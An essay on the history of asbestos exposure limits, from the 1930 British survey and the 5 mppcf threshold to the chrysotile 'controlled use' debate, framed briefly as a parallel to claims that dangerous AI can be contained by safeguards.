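# Asbestos exposure limits, the doctrine of controlled use, and claims that dangerous AI can be contained

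## What asbestos is, how it causes disease and how exposure is measured

Asbestos is the commercial name for six silicate minerals that grow as bundles of thin, strong fibres. For most of the twentieth century manufacturers put it into insulation, cement, brake linings, textiles and ships. People who breathe the dust can develop asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Asbestos* (2024), estimates that asbestos exposure at work caused more than 200,000 deaths in 2016, over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancer.

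Physicians had established by about 1930 that asbestos dust scars the lungs. Hygienists, companies and governments responded by setting a limit on the concentration of dust in workplace air, below which they considered the work safe. Regulators have since lowered the limit many times. The first American figure, from 1938, corresponds very roughly to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, while the European Union now allows 0.01. Some people continued to believe that a limit could make asbestos safe to use after there was strong evidence that it causes cancer, and some still defend this view for chrysotile, the most common kind. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence now make a similar claim, that safeguards, security, monitoring and limits on access can keep a dangerous ability from doing harm while the ability itself exists.

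### The minerals and their uses

*Overview of Asbestos-Related Disorders* (Redlich, James and Linde, 2023), a reference article for physicians, divides asbestos minerals into two families. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a serpentine mineral with curly fibres. The other five are amphiboles, with straight fibres: crocidolite (blue asbestos), amosite (brown), tremolite, anthophyllite and actinolite. Chrysotile made up most of the asbestos ever mined and is the only kind still traded. Industry also used crocidolite and amosite on a large scale, while tremolite matters mostly as an impurity in other minerals, including some chrysotile ore. Amphibole fibres stay longer in the lung, and the British government's toxicological overview, *Asbestos*, rates chrysotile as generally less potent, though how much less is one of the main disputes in the field.

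Asbestos became popular because it resists heat, is strong and flexible, and is the only mineral that people can weave into cloth. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) quotes the journalist Paul Brodeur as saying that about a million chrysotile fibrils fit side by side in one inch, compared with 3,800 glass fibrils or 630 human hairs. The H. W. Johns company was selling an asbestos pipe covering by 1874. The United States consumed over 700,000 tons of asbestos a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 2000 this had fallen to 14,600 tons.

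The fineness that made asbestos useful also makes it hard to handle safely. When someone saws, drills or tears a product that contains it, bundles of asbestos split lengthwise into fibres too thin to see, which stay in the air for hours. This exposes people well beyond mines and factories, including insulators, demolition workers, and families who breathe fibres from a worker's clothes or hair.

### From fibre to disease

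An inhaled fibre's size and shape affect where it ends up. Mucus in the airways carries some fibres up to the throat, and the person swallows them. Others reach the alveoli, the tiny sacs where oxygen enters the blood, and the lung clears the longer ones slowly.

Macrophages, the cells that normally clear debris from the alveoli by swallowing it, then try to engulf the fibre. A long fibre may be bigger than the cell, so repeated attempts fail. *Asbestosis* (Redlich, James and Linde, 2023) describes how the macrophages release signalling molecules and growth factors, which cause inflammation and oxidative injury. The tissue responds by laying down collagen, which forms scars. Scarred lungs are stiff and pass oxygen poorly into the blood, so the patient becomes breathless on exertion, often with a dry cough. The scarring can advance for years after exposure stops. Doctors can relieve asbestosis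 but have no specific treatment for it.

Researchers understand less about how asbestos causes cancer. In most accounts, the same chronic inflammation produces reactive by-products that can damage DNA over many years, and fibres may also physically disturb the chromosomes of dividing cells. Some fibres reach the lining of the chest or abdomen, where they can cause a cancer called mesothelioma.

Mesothelioma is easier to trace to asbestos than lung cancer is. It is rare and has few other known causes, so even a handful of cases among one group of workers stands out. Lung cancer is common, and smoking causes most of it. No one can tell from a single tumour in an asbestos worker who smoked what caused it, so the excess can be seen only by comparing death rates across many workers. Smoking and asbestos also multiply each other's effect on the risk of lung cancer. If smoking raised a man's risk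 tenfold and asbestos doubled it (invented figures, for illustration), the two together would raise it twentyfold. Lung cancer can also appear in asbestos workers who have no asbestosis, so a limit that prevents asbestosis may not prevent lung cancer.

Asbestosis is mainly a disease of heavy exposure and may have a threshold, a cumulative dose below which it does not develop. Corn and Corn (1995), in *Changing Approaches to Assessment of Environmental Inhalation Risk*, associate asbestos-related cancers with lower doses as well. Regulators now assume that these cancers have no threshold. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023) classes asbestos as a "non-threshold carcinogen", for which scientists cannot identify a harmless level of exposure.

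Asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma usually appear decades after first exposure to asbestos. This delay, called latency, is usually 20 to 40 years for asbestosis and 20 to 30 years for lung cancer, and has a median of about 40 years for mesothelioma, according to two reference articles by Redlich and colleagues, which their publisher last updated in May 2026. Korean data suggest that these ranges are not universal. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,110 officially recognised cases of asbestosis and found a mean latency of about 45 years. A companion study from 2022, *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, found means of 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 for lung cancer, the reverse of the textbook order. Some of the difference probably comes from who is in the data. About 30% of the Korean asbestosis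 patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near mines, factories or other sources, and people with this lighter exposure fell ill later. The registry also covers only recent years, so it misses anyone who fell ill early.

The delay between exposure and disease is the main difficulty in setting a limit. A hygienist who examines workers five years after a factory opens will find almost no asbestos disease, however dusty the air is. Evidence that a limit was too high appears only a generation after the exposure it permitted.

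### Counting dust

Hygienists needed a way to measure dust before they could set a limit, and their early instrument measured dust in general rather than asbestos specifically. In 1922 Leonard Greenburg and G. W. Smith built the impinger, which Corn and Corn describe as the standard American dust sampler for over 40 years. A pump pulled a known volume of air through a narrow nozzle at high speed into water, which trapped the dust. The hygienist counted the particles in a little of the water under a microscope, then scaled the count up to get a figure in millions of particles per cubic foot of air (mppcf). One mppcf is about 35 particles per cubic centimetre, so a limit of 5 mppcf allowed about 177.

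Hygienists saw few fibres in samples from the early asbestos textile mills, so they counted every particle, including grains of rock and scraps of cotton. An mppcf reading therefore measures how dusty a room was, and workers in two rooms with the same reading could have inhaled very different amounts of asbestos.

The membrane filter replaced the impinger in the 1960s and 1970s. A pump worn by the worker draws air through a fine filter, which an analyst then examines at 400 to 450 times magnification under a phase-contrast microscope, which makes transparent objects visible. *Recommended Procedures for Sampling and Counting Asbestos Fibers*, by the Joint AIHA-ACGIH Aerosol Hazards Evaluation Committee, sets out the American version of the method. The analyst counts only fibres longer than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The current European rule adds that a fibre must be less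 than 3 micrometres wide and more than three times as long as it is wide. The analyst divides the estimated number of fibres on the filter by the volume of air to get fibres per cubic centimetre, or f/cc. Some authorities write this as fibres per millilitre.

The newer unit, fibres per cubic centimetre (f/cc), is far closer to the hazard, but it excludes short fibres. The optical microscope also misses the thinnest fibres, which the European Union acknowledges are harmful. From 21 December 2029, an EU directive requires member states to use electron microscopy or an equally accurate method, and its preamble warns that this could detect considerably more fibres in the same air. An f/cc figure is therefore best read as an index of exposure rather than a full count, and a low figure can still mean many fibres. A worker inhales roughly 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, which contains about 100,000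 countable fibres at 0.01 f/cc and about 300 million at 30 f/cc.

Old readings need to be converted into new units because most of the workers whose deaths established the cancer risk were exposed when dust was measured in mppcf. In *A Comparison of Impinger and Membrane Filter Techniques for Evaluating Air Samples*, Ayer, Lynch and Fanney compared the two methods in asbestos plants for the US Public Health Service. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply mppcf by six, so 5 mppcf becomes 30 f/cc, a figure Corn and Corn mark as approximate.

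No single multiplier holds, however. A 2025 paper, *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort of chrysotile miners*, draws on paired samples from Canadian mines and mills, with impinger readings between 0.04 and 9.12 mppcf. The best fit across all sites was a curve:

log₁₀ F = 0.71 × log₁₀ M + 0.76

Here F is the fibre concentration in f/cc and M is the impinger reading in mppcf. At 5 mppcf the curve gives about 18 f/cc, well below the 30 f/cc given by the rule of thumb, which multiplies the impinger reading by six. At 0.1 mppcf the curve gives about 1.1 f/cc, eleven times the reading. The curve is an average for one industry, and a textile mill or an insulation workshop, with a different mixture of dust, would need its own. If men recorded at 5 mppcf really breathed 18 f/cc, then less asbestos caused their cancers than the standard conversion implies, and each fibre was more dangerous.

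Studies of disease usually express a worker's total dose in fibre-years, the average concentration multiplied by the years worked. Someone who breathes an average of 2 f/cc for 10 years accumulates 20 fibre-years. At 30 f/cc, the same dose takes eight months.

### Who sets the limits

A threshold limit value (TLV) is the maximum workplace concentration recommended by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association, and a TLV has no legal force until a government copies it into law, as governments often did. Several US states had written 5 mppcf into their rules by 1942, before ACGIH adopted the figure. A permissible exposure limit (PEL) is a legally enforceable maximum set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that began work in 1971. Most of these limits are eight-hour time-weighted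 averages, so an employer may exceed the limit for part of a shift, up to a separate short-term ceiling, if exposure is low enough during the rest.

The law behind the PEL requires OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", so a PEL depends partly on engineering and cost. In *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite, and Actinolite* (1986), OSHA cut the limit to 0.2 f/cc and wrote that workers at that level would still face a significant risk.

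Published histories of these numbers contradict one another, most importantly on the emergency limit that OSHA issued on 7 December 1971 (OSHA's index entry, *Asbestos* (1971), confirms the date). Corn and Corn put the limit at 2 f/cc. The regulatory history in the 1986 rule gives 5 f/cc with a peak of 10. Martonik, Nash and Grossman, who worked at the Labor Department, give the same figures in *The History of OSHA's Asbestos Rulemakings and Some Distinctive Approaches* (2001). Corn and Corn's error may have arisen because the trade unions had petitioned for 2 f/cc. Martonik and colleagues also misdate the 1994 rule to 19 August; OSHA (1995), in a notice correcting that rule, gives 10 August.

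According to *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos*, a year-by-year listing from the files of an American insulation manufacturer, ACGIH kept its official limit at 5 mppcf for 28 years and never adopted 12 f/cc. Many accounts say it lowered its limit to 12 f/cc in 1968, but the listing has that figure (or 2 mppcf) only as a "notice of intended change" in 1968 and 1969. ACGIH replaced that proposal with 5 f/cc in 1970 and adopted 5 f/cc in 1974. OSHA took 12 f/cc as its first PEL in May 1971, through an older rule for federal contractors, although ACGIH had already proposed the lower limit.

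| Date | Body | Limit | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1938 | US Public Health Service study | 5 mppcf (very roughly 30 f/cc) | Recommendation | Lemen and Landrigan |
| 1946 | ACGIH | 5 mppcf | TLV until 1974 | *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos* |
| 1968 | ACGIH | 12 f/cc or 2 mppcf | Proposal, never adopted | same listing |
| 1968 | British Occupational Hygiene Society | 2 f/cc for chrysotile | Recommendation; British limit by 1971 | Martonik and colleagues, for 1971 |
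| 1970 | ACGIH | 5 f/cc | Proposal | ACGIH listing |
| May 1971 | OSHA | 12 f/cc | PEL | OSHA, 1986 rule |
| December 1971 | OSHA | 5 f/cc, peak 10 | Emergency PEL | 1986 rule |
| June 1972 | OSHA | 5 f/cc, ceiling 10 | PEL, effective July 1972 | 1986 rule |
| 1974 | ACGIH | 5 f/cc | TLV | ACGIH listing |
| July 1976 | OSHA | 2 f/cc | PEL, under the 1972 rule | 1986 rule |
| 1980 | ACGIH | chrysotile 2, amosite 0.5, crocidolite 0.2 f/cc | TLVs by fibre type | ACGIH listing |
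| June 1986 | OSHA | 0.2 f/cc | PEL | 1986 rule |
| August 1994 | OSHA | 0.1 f/cc | PEL for all industries | OSHA, abstract of the 1994 rule |
| November 2023 | European Union | 0.01 f/cc | Binding minimum for member states | European Union |

EU member states had to enforce the European limit of 0.01 f/cc, previously 0.1, from 21 December 2025, according to EU-OSHA's *Exposure to asbestos at work*. From 21 December 2029, each must apply either 0.01 f/cc with the thinnest fibres counted or 0.002 f/cc without them. Britain has decided to keep its limit of 0.1 f/cc, and the British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) describes the European limit as ten times tighter. The difference can be smaller in practice because Britain averages exposure over four hours and the EU averages it over eight. A worker who spends four hours at 0.1 f/cc and the next four in clean air is exactly at the British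 limit, but averages 0.05 f/cc over eight hours, five times the European limit.

People who accept the same table of limits still disagree about what any such limit can achieve. The oldest position is that hygienists can find a concentration at which people may work for a lifetime without falling ill, and that employers can keep to it. Supporters of controlled use apply that reasoning to chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still sold, and hold that its use may continue as long as exposure stays below a set limit. Advocates of a ban want the use of all types of asbestos to end. WHO calls this the most efficient way to prevent asbestos disease, and more than 50 of its member states have passed laws to end use. In a 1999 review, *The hazards of chrysotile asbestos*, the Collegium Ramazzini, an international society of specialists in occupational and environmental medicine, argued for a worldwide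 ban on the grounds that safer substitutes are readily available, the health risks are unacceptable in rich and industrialising countries alike, and controlled use is not possible in practice.

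## The case for a protective dust limit, 1930 to 1946

Hygienists who wanted a dust limit believed that workers who breathed more asbestos dust, or breathed it for longer, fell ill more often, so cleaner air should mean less disease. They also believed that the lungs tolerate some dust, and that nobody would fall ill below a certain concentration. Corn and Corn describe both ideas as working principles that industrial hygienists and physicians developed in the 1930s. If both are true, an employer can keep using a dangerous material as long as the dust stays below that concentration. By 1930 there was good evidence that asbestosis was more common at higher doses. It is much harder to establish that a concentration is harmless, because that requires showing that people who worked in that air for decades stayed well.

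### The British survey

In February 1928 the British Home Office, whose inspectors oversaw factories, learned of an asbestos worker whose lungs were scarred badly enough to need hospital treatment. Doctors could rule out tuberculosis and other causes. The Home Office had previously known of only two deaths that experts attributed even partly to asbestos, and it wanted to know whether the new case was a rarity or a sign of a general hazard. It assigned E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, an engineering inspector, to investigate. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) was the first large study of the disease.

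They limited the survey to people who breathed nearly pure asbestos dust, because nobody could interpret the effects of a mixed dust without first knowing what asbestos did alone. They estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain did this work. Merewether examined 374 of them and set aside 11 whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have caused the changes in their lungs. He took a full work history from each person, examined their chest, and had 133 people X-rayed. Long-serving workers were scarce, so he chose as many of them as he could.

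Of the remaining 363 workers, 95 (26.2%) had definite fibrosis, and another 21 had early signs that Merewether did not count. The share rose steeply with years in the industry.

| Years worked with asbestos | Examined | With fibrosis | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

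Merewether and Price warned against reading the 26% as the rate for the whole industry, because they had chosen so many long-serving workers. In several factories with a total of 775 workers, 483 had been there for less than five years. After correcting for this, they put the rate at rather less than one in eight for all workers, and rather less than one in three for those with at least five years' service. Age and sex made no apparent difference.

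They also compared dust levels across jobs, using about 50 air samples and setting spinning at 1. Dry cloth weaving without local ventilation came to 1.95, opening or shovelling fibre to 2.34, and filling sacks by hand inside a settling chamber to 6.84, which they thought was an undercount. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, about half of those in the dustier processes had fibrosis, compared with 2 of 30 spinners and workers in similar jobs. Fibrosis was common in the dusty jobs from about the fifth year, and among spinners only from about the fifteenth.

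Merewether and Price inferred that a worker must inhale some minimum quantity of dust before general scarring develops, and that thinner dust takes longer to supply it. The lungs also clear some of the dust they take in. They suggested that in spinning, dust had built up only a little faster than the lungs removed it. If factories cut the dust further, disabling disease would at first take longer to develop and then, as the methods improved, almost disappear. They presented this as a hypothesis that the evidence favoured.

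They set no numerical target, but wrote that to keep the disease from developing fully within an average working lifetime, factories would have to bring dust below the level that had been usual in spinning. This is a weaker aim than preventing the disease. If lower dust levels only delay the scarring, some workers will become breathless after they retire, and a survey of current workers will miss them.

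Price's half of the report described how to reduce the dust. He recommended exhaust ventilation close to the source, enclosed machines, wet weaving, machine feeding in place of handwork, and separate rooms for dusty processes, so that spinners would not breathe dust from the crushing plant. Merewether considered respirators a second line of defence because they stopped only part of the dust, workers disliked wearing them, and they could give a false sense of security. He expected a great reduction in fibrosis within about a decade. He thought the only reliable test of the precautions would be the records of regular medical examinations.

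Merewether and Price acknowledged that, with one exception, they had examined only people who were at work that day. During the inquiry they heard of former asbestos workers with chest complaints who were at home or in sanatoria. Leaving these people out made the disease look rarer than it was, so the omission does not weaken the conclusion that asbestos dust was a serious hazard.

### The regulations of 1931

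According to the American epidemiologist David Ozonoff, Britain legislated within a year to suppress the dust and require periodic medical examinations. The Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 applied to listed processes in factories and workshops, such as opening, mixing, spinning and weaving the fibre and making insulating slabs and mattresses. They required ventilation but set no numerical limit on dust. They mostly did not cover workers who fitted insulation in ships and buildings.

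Merewether and Price had called the insulating of boilers, pipes, engines and parts of ships the most important use of asbestos outside manufacturing, and had noted that contractors did much of it on board ship. But they had not examined these workers, or the many others who breathed mixed dusts in which asbestos commonly made up no more than a fifth. The evidence therefore came from the factories, and the law covered roughly the jobs that had been studied.

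### Five million particles

The American dust limit came from a study of North Carolina's asbestos mills. *Study of asbestosis in asbestos textile industry* (Dreessen, Dallavalle and colleagues, 1938) reported the results for the US Public Health Service. The researchers sampled the air with an impinger, estimated how much dust each worker breathed, and compared those estimates with the results of medical examinations, including chest X-rays. ACGIH later described the study as covering 541 employees in three plants, but Lina Taenzer, in a student paper called *Asbestos: A Case of Adaptive Regulation*, gives 447 workers in four factories.

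Dreessen and colleagues found, as Merewether and Price had, that asbestosis became more common with heavier dust exposure and longer service. Their new claim concerned workers whose average exposure was below 5 mppcf, among whom they found three possible cases, all of which they classed as doubtful. Above that level they found many well-established cases. At 5 to 9.9 mppcf, 7 of 36 workers had asbestosis.

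They stated their conclusion twice, with different degrees of confidence. In one passage, which Corn and Corn quote, they wrote that if dust stayed below 5 mppcf, it seemed that "new cases of asbestosis would not appear". In another, they offered the figure "tentatively", as a threshold to use "until better data are available".

The proposed limit was practical. Inspectors could check it with standard equipment, and mills could work towards it. It would also have greatly reduced the dust in many workplaces. Fulton, Dooley and colleagues (1935), in *Asbestosis*, a survey by Pennsylvania's Department of Labor and Industry, measured an average of 44 mppcf in the preparing and carding rooms of four plants. Cutting that to 5 would have removed almost nine-tenths of the dust. Their measurements also showed that ordinary methods could lower dust counts substantially. Weaving brake lining wet instead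 of dry lowered the count from 27.0 to 6.1 mppcf. Where one plant wove cloth dry, electric fans just behind the weavers lowered it from 33.3 to 9.9 by blowing the dust away from their faces.

### Adoption by ACGIH in 1946

American hygienists were by then compiling lists of "maximum allowable concentrations" for many substances. According to Corn and Corn, the term meant the highest concentration that hygienists believed a person could breathe throughout the working day, indefinitely, without injury. In 1946 ACGIH listed asbestos at 5 mppcf. According to Taenzer, ACGIH renamed its limits "threshold limit values" in 1948 so that readers would not think briefly exceeding one was dangerous in itself.

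ACGIH took the number from Dreessen and colleagues. Its 1962 documentation still cited their study as the source and stated that the limit was meant to prevent asbestosis, so the limit was not evidence of safety from cancer. Dreessen and colleagues had proposed the number as a provisional threshold based on one survey, but under ACGIH's definition it was supposed to protect people exposed indefinitely. Castleman and Ziem (1988) argue in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* that industry had too much say in how ACGIH set its limits.

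Schachtman Law's *Fiber Follies*, a 2026 essay by a lawyer who thinks the current American limit is needlessly strict for chrysotile, says that the federal government also relied on ACGIH's figure of 5 mppcf as protective throughout wartime manufacturing and into the 1960s. It concedes that the government often failed to keep to the figure in its own shipyards.

### The shipyard survey

A wartime study of those shipyards seemed to support the view that people could tolerate moderate exposure. *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, by Fleischer, Viles and colleagues, was published in January 1946. Three of the four authors were naval reserve officers, and the fourth, Philip Drinker, was chief health consultant to the US Maritime Commission. They visited two navy yards and two private yards with navy contracts, measured the dust and collected chest X-rays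 of 1,074 pipe coverers, the workers who wrapped ships' pipes and boilers in insulation.

The air on board ship was often very dusty. Average counts ranged from 11 mppcf in the cleanest yard to 142 in the dustiest, and most of the work on board had no exhaust ventilation. Yet only three of the 1,074 men had asbestosis, and Fleischer and colleagues concluded that covering pipes on naval vessels was "a relatively safe occupation". They attributed the low figure to the way the men worked. Pipe coverers changed jobs every few days or weeks, only one or two at a time did the dustiest tasks, and they also handled materials without asbestos, such as glass wool. This could reassure a supporter of a limit, because if workers who at times breathed far more than 5 mppcf were healthy, steady exposure to 5 mppcf looked cautious.

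The paper itself did not go that far. It treated counts below 5 mppcf as a sign of good dust control, but it said that exposure in this trade varied too much for anyone to set a threshold, and that conclusions from textile mills did not apply to the trade.

The survey may also have come too early to detect asbestosis in many of the men. Manufacturers began developing the navy's amosite felt in 1934, and amosite pipe covering first went into naval vessels in 1937. Fleischer and colleagues submitted their paper in September 1945, so nobody in the survey could have worked with the felt for more than about 11 years, or with the pipe covering for more than about 8, although some men had handled older asbestos materials before that. The three men with asbestosis had each done this kind of work for more than 20 years. Because only such long-serving men had the disease, Fleischer and colleagues concluded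 that the occupation was not dangerous. It could equally mean that the other men had not yet worked there long enough to develop it. The share of 20-year men who were ill would settle the matter, but it can't be worked out from the overall rate of 3 in 1,074.

### What the 1938 data could show

The limit itself has the same problem. ACGIH re-examined the North Carolina figures in 1971, in a passage that Corn and Corn reproduce. Of the 105 workers who had breathed less than 5 mppcf, 82 had worked for less than five years, and only 4 had worked for more than ten. More than half of the asbestos workers in the study were under 30.

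Merewether and Price had already found no definite case among 89 British workers with less than five years' service, although some of them worked in very dusty jobs. The 82 short-service Americans were therefore unlikely to have shown much disease at any concentration. Among British spinners with 10 to 14 years' service, 6.7% had fibrosis, a rate that would produce about a quarter of one case among the four Americans who had served more than ten years. Dreessen and colleagues would probably have seen no clear case among those four even if the air at 5 mppcf had been as harmful as the air in a British spinning room.

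The three doubtful cases make up 3% of the 105 workers. But all three were probably among the 23 with at least five years' service, and if so, they make up 13% of the workers who had been there long enough to be informative.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a mill employs 500 people and that its dust gives asbestosis to one worker in three, always 20 years after that person starts. Suppose also that workers leave and newcomers replace them at a steady rate, so that the people present on any given day have served five years on average. About 1.8% of the workforce (e⁻⁴), or nine people, will then have served at least 20 years, and three of them will be ill. Although a third of the people who start work at the mill will develop the disease, a doctor who examines everyone there finds three cases in 500, or 0.6%, which is almost the same result as in a mill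 with harmless dust. If those three have already left because they could no longer manage the work, the doctor finds none.

Real surveys missed people in this way. ACGIH's 1971 review called the North Carolina study a "point-in-time" survey in which many of the ill were missing and nobody had counted the dead. Merewether and Price's survey had the same defect, but it mattered less because they wanted to show that asbestos caused disease, and the missing patients would only have added to their case. In the North Carolina study, Dreessen and colleagues wanted to show that some workers did not get the disease, so each missing patient could have been a counterexample.

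Taenzer reports that 150 employees had lost their jobs 15 months before the study and that the investigators did not take their health into account. Some accounts add that the mills had dismissed sick workers before the investigators arrived, but there is little evidence for this. Taenzer does not say that the 150 were ill or that the mills dismissed them for that reason. Even if illness had nothing to do with the job losses, the loss of 150 people from a workforce of about 500 would make the survey a poor guide to what had happened to workers in those mills.

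### Two refusals in 1935

Three years earlier, Fulton and colleagues had faced the same question and declined to give a number. They examined 56 Pennsylvania textile workers exposed to asbestos, choosing those with the longest service where they could. Fourteen (25%) had asbestosis, and two more were doubtful cases. In the preparing and carding rooms, where the air averaged 44 mppcf, 9 of 14 workers had definite or doubtful disease. So did 4 of 18 weavers and spinners, at an average of 17 mppcf, and 3 of 24 winders, twisters and workers in similar jobs, at an average of 4.64 mppcf.

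This is good evidence that disease becomes more common as dose rises, but it does not suggest that disease stops below 5 mppcf. Only two of the 56 diagnoses were doubtful, so at least one of the three in the group with the least dust was a definite case. The average includes some higher readings, up to 20.6 mppcf, so that worker may have breathed more than 5 mppcf. Fulton and colleagues thought their group was too small for definite conclusions and wrote that they could not establish a maximum safe concentration.

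They had also given up the best way to find one. To win the cooperation of employers and workers, they agreed not to tell either side what they found in any particular person, and to destroy the records that identified the people they examined. Nobody could re-examine the same 56 people ten years later to see which of the healthy ones had become ill.

Physicians at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company reached a similar view in the same year. In a paper by Lanza and others that Taenzer quotes, they wrote that experience "does not warrant an attempt to define a standard of dustiness for asbestos dust". Among the workers they examined with more than three years' exposure, they had found asbestosis in about 53%.

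### Was the limit reasonable for its time?

Some later historians defend the hygienists, arguing that they worked with the methods they had. *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos*, by Franke and Paustenbach (2011), describes toxicology and industrial hygiene as in their infancy until the mid-1940s. ACGIH was founded only in 1938, and laboratories did not generally run long-term animal studies until the 1950s or 1960s. Franke and Paustenbach also write that there were no national guidelines or regulations on airborne contaminants in the first half of the century. That is an overstatement, since Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 and ACGIH issued its guideline in 1946. Barlow, Sahmel and colleagues (2017) give a similar account in *History of knowledge and evolution of occupational health and regulatory aspects*, writing that hygienists could not describe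 precisely how disease rose with exposure until the membrane filter arrived in the late 1960s.

Dennis Paustenbach is a co-author of both papers. He founded ChemRisk, a consulting firm that has worked for companies defending asbestos lawsuits. Those companies benefit from the view that nobody could have known better, though that does not make the history wrong. Corn and Corn are more critical. Both worked at Johns Hopkins University, and Morton Corn had run OSHA in the 1970s. They write that people now regard Dreessen's study as "flawed and extremely limited", and that the limit became fixed by time and usage while newer data accumulated. They are sympathetic mainly in stressing how much regulators depended on the available instruments.

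The defence is convincing about instruments, since nobody in 1938 had a routine way to count only fibres and an impinger was a sensible choice. It is less convincing about the workers' short service and the missing patients, because noticing those problems took no new technology. Merewether and Price had sought out long-serving workers for this reason, had warned that sick workers tend to leave the industry, and had asked for regular examinations to test whether dust control worked. Fulton and colleagues had similar data and declined to name a safe level. Dreessen and colleagues could have done the same, though they did mark their figure as provisional.

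In *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, David Egilman, a physician who often testified for plaintiffs in asbestos cases, and Alexander Reinert argue that people knew the guideline was inadequate when it was first proposed, and that it drew severe criticism from 1946 onwards. Corn and Corn, by contrast, write that nobody appraised it critically until a scientific conference in 1964. The 1935 papers support a narrower claim than Egilman and Reinert's. They show that informed investigators knew nobody had yet found a safe concentration, but not that anyone had proved 5 mppcf to be harmful.

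## The case for controlled use of chrysotile

Supporters of controlled use kept the idea of a protective limit but narrowed it to one mineral, chrysotile. In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and his colleagues linked mesothelioma to crocidolite (blue asbestos) in South Africa, and manufacturers elsewhere began to treat it as the dangerous kind. The history *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* (Tweedale and McCulloch 2004) quotes the British producer Turner & Newall assuring a worried buyer in 1968 that white asbestos, or chrysotile, "has not been similarly implicated". British companies had stopped importing crocidolite by 1969. At a government inquiry in 1976 they argued that they could keep using chrysotile and amosite within certain thresholds, a position that became the doctrine of controlled use. The government accepted that chrysotile rarely caused mesothelioma.

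Defenders of controlled use do not usually claim that chrysotile is harmless. Clément Godbout, president of the Chrysotile Institute in Montreal, called it "a product with potential risk and it has to be controlled" in *Exporting an Epidemic* (2010), an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The fullest recent statement of the case is *Submission to the EPA's Request for Additional Information* (2026), by Robert Nolan of the International Environmental Research Foundation in New York and the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman. They told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that controlled use is feasible and that many parts of the world have long practised it.

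Defenders argue that the lungs clear chrysotile quickly, and that amphiboles and very heavy dust caused most past asbestos deaths. They add that modern products bind the fibre in cement, that substitutes have their own risks, and that poor countries need cheap pipes and roofs.

### How long the fibres stay in the lung

The biological argument is that chrysotile breaks down in the lung more readily than amphibole asbestos. Chrysotile consists of a sheet of silica joined to a slightly larger sheet containing magnesium. The mismatch makes the double sheet roll into a thin tube with the magnesium on the outside. When a macrophage surrounds the fibre, it exposes the fibre to acid, which dissolves the magnesium. The tube then breaks into short pieces that the lung can clear. Amphiboles are built from double chains of silica and resist the acid. *Crystal structure determination of a lifelong biopersistent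 asbestos fibre* (2021) describes an amphibole fibre from the lung of a mesothelioma patient. X-rays showed that the fibre had stayed intact for life.

*Health risk of chrysotile revisited* (Bernstein, Dunnigan and Hesterberg, 2013), a review that the International Chrysotile Association helped to fund, relies on inhalation experiments at doses too low to overwhelm the lung's ability to clear dust. In them, the lungs quickly cleared chrysotile fibres longer than 20 micrometres, and the fibres did not reach the lining of the chest or cause scarring. Long fibres that fall apart quickly have less time to cause the inflammation that follows when macrophages fail to swallow them.

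In *The Use of Chrysotile Asbestos in Quebec*, a report from Quebec's public health institute, De Guire, Labrèche and colleagues (2005) accepted that chrysotile does not last as long as amphiboles in the lungs of rats, but denied that this shows it does not cause cancer. The fibre's length and width, its toxicity to cells and its interference with cell division may matter too. The evidence that chrysotile causes cancer comes from studies of exposed workers and from animal experiments, so it does not depend on knowing the mechanism.

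Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, add that chrysotile can initiate cancer before it disappears from the lungs. They object to using counts of the fibres left in people's lungs to infer which type of asbestos did the damage. In one British study, only 2% of the fibres were chrysotile, although it made up as much as 90% of the asbestos used in Britain. Because chrysotile dissolves, a count made decades after exposure will miss most of it, whatever harm it did.

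Fast clearance also protects people less if they breathe the dust every day. If fibres arrive at a steady rate, the amount in the lung settles at that rate multiplied by the average time a fibre stays. Halving the time halves the amount, but the lung is never free of fibres while the work continues. Fast clearance is therefore a good reason to expect chrysotile to be less potent than the amphiboles, but not to expect it to be harmless. WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classes every type of asbestos as a known human carcinogen.

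### Were amphiboles to blame?

National death rates give the defenders some independent support. The United States and Britain used similar amounts of asbestos per person, but Britain has had a much higher rate of mesothelioma. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* (2018) attributes the difference to lower American imports of amphiboles and describes the risk of mesothelioma from chrysotile as low.

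Some researchers suspect that amphiboles explain even the mesotheliomas of chrysotile workers. McDonald and McDonald (1997), in *Chrysotile, tremolite and carcinogenicity*, discuss the possibility that the amphibole tremolite, present in the ore, causes a disproportionate share of them. Chatfield (2025) describes an examination of such workers' lungs, which found that tremolite had built up and only 4% of the fibres were chrysotile. As with the British study, the chrysotile may have done harm before it cleared from the lungs.

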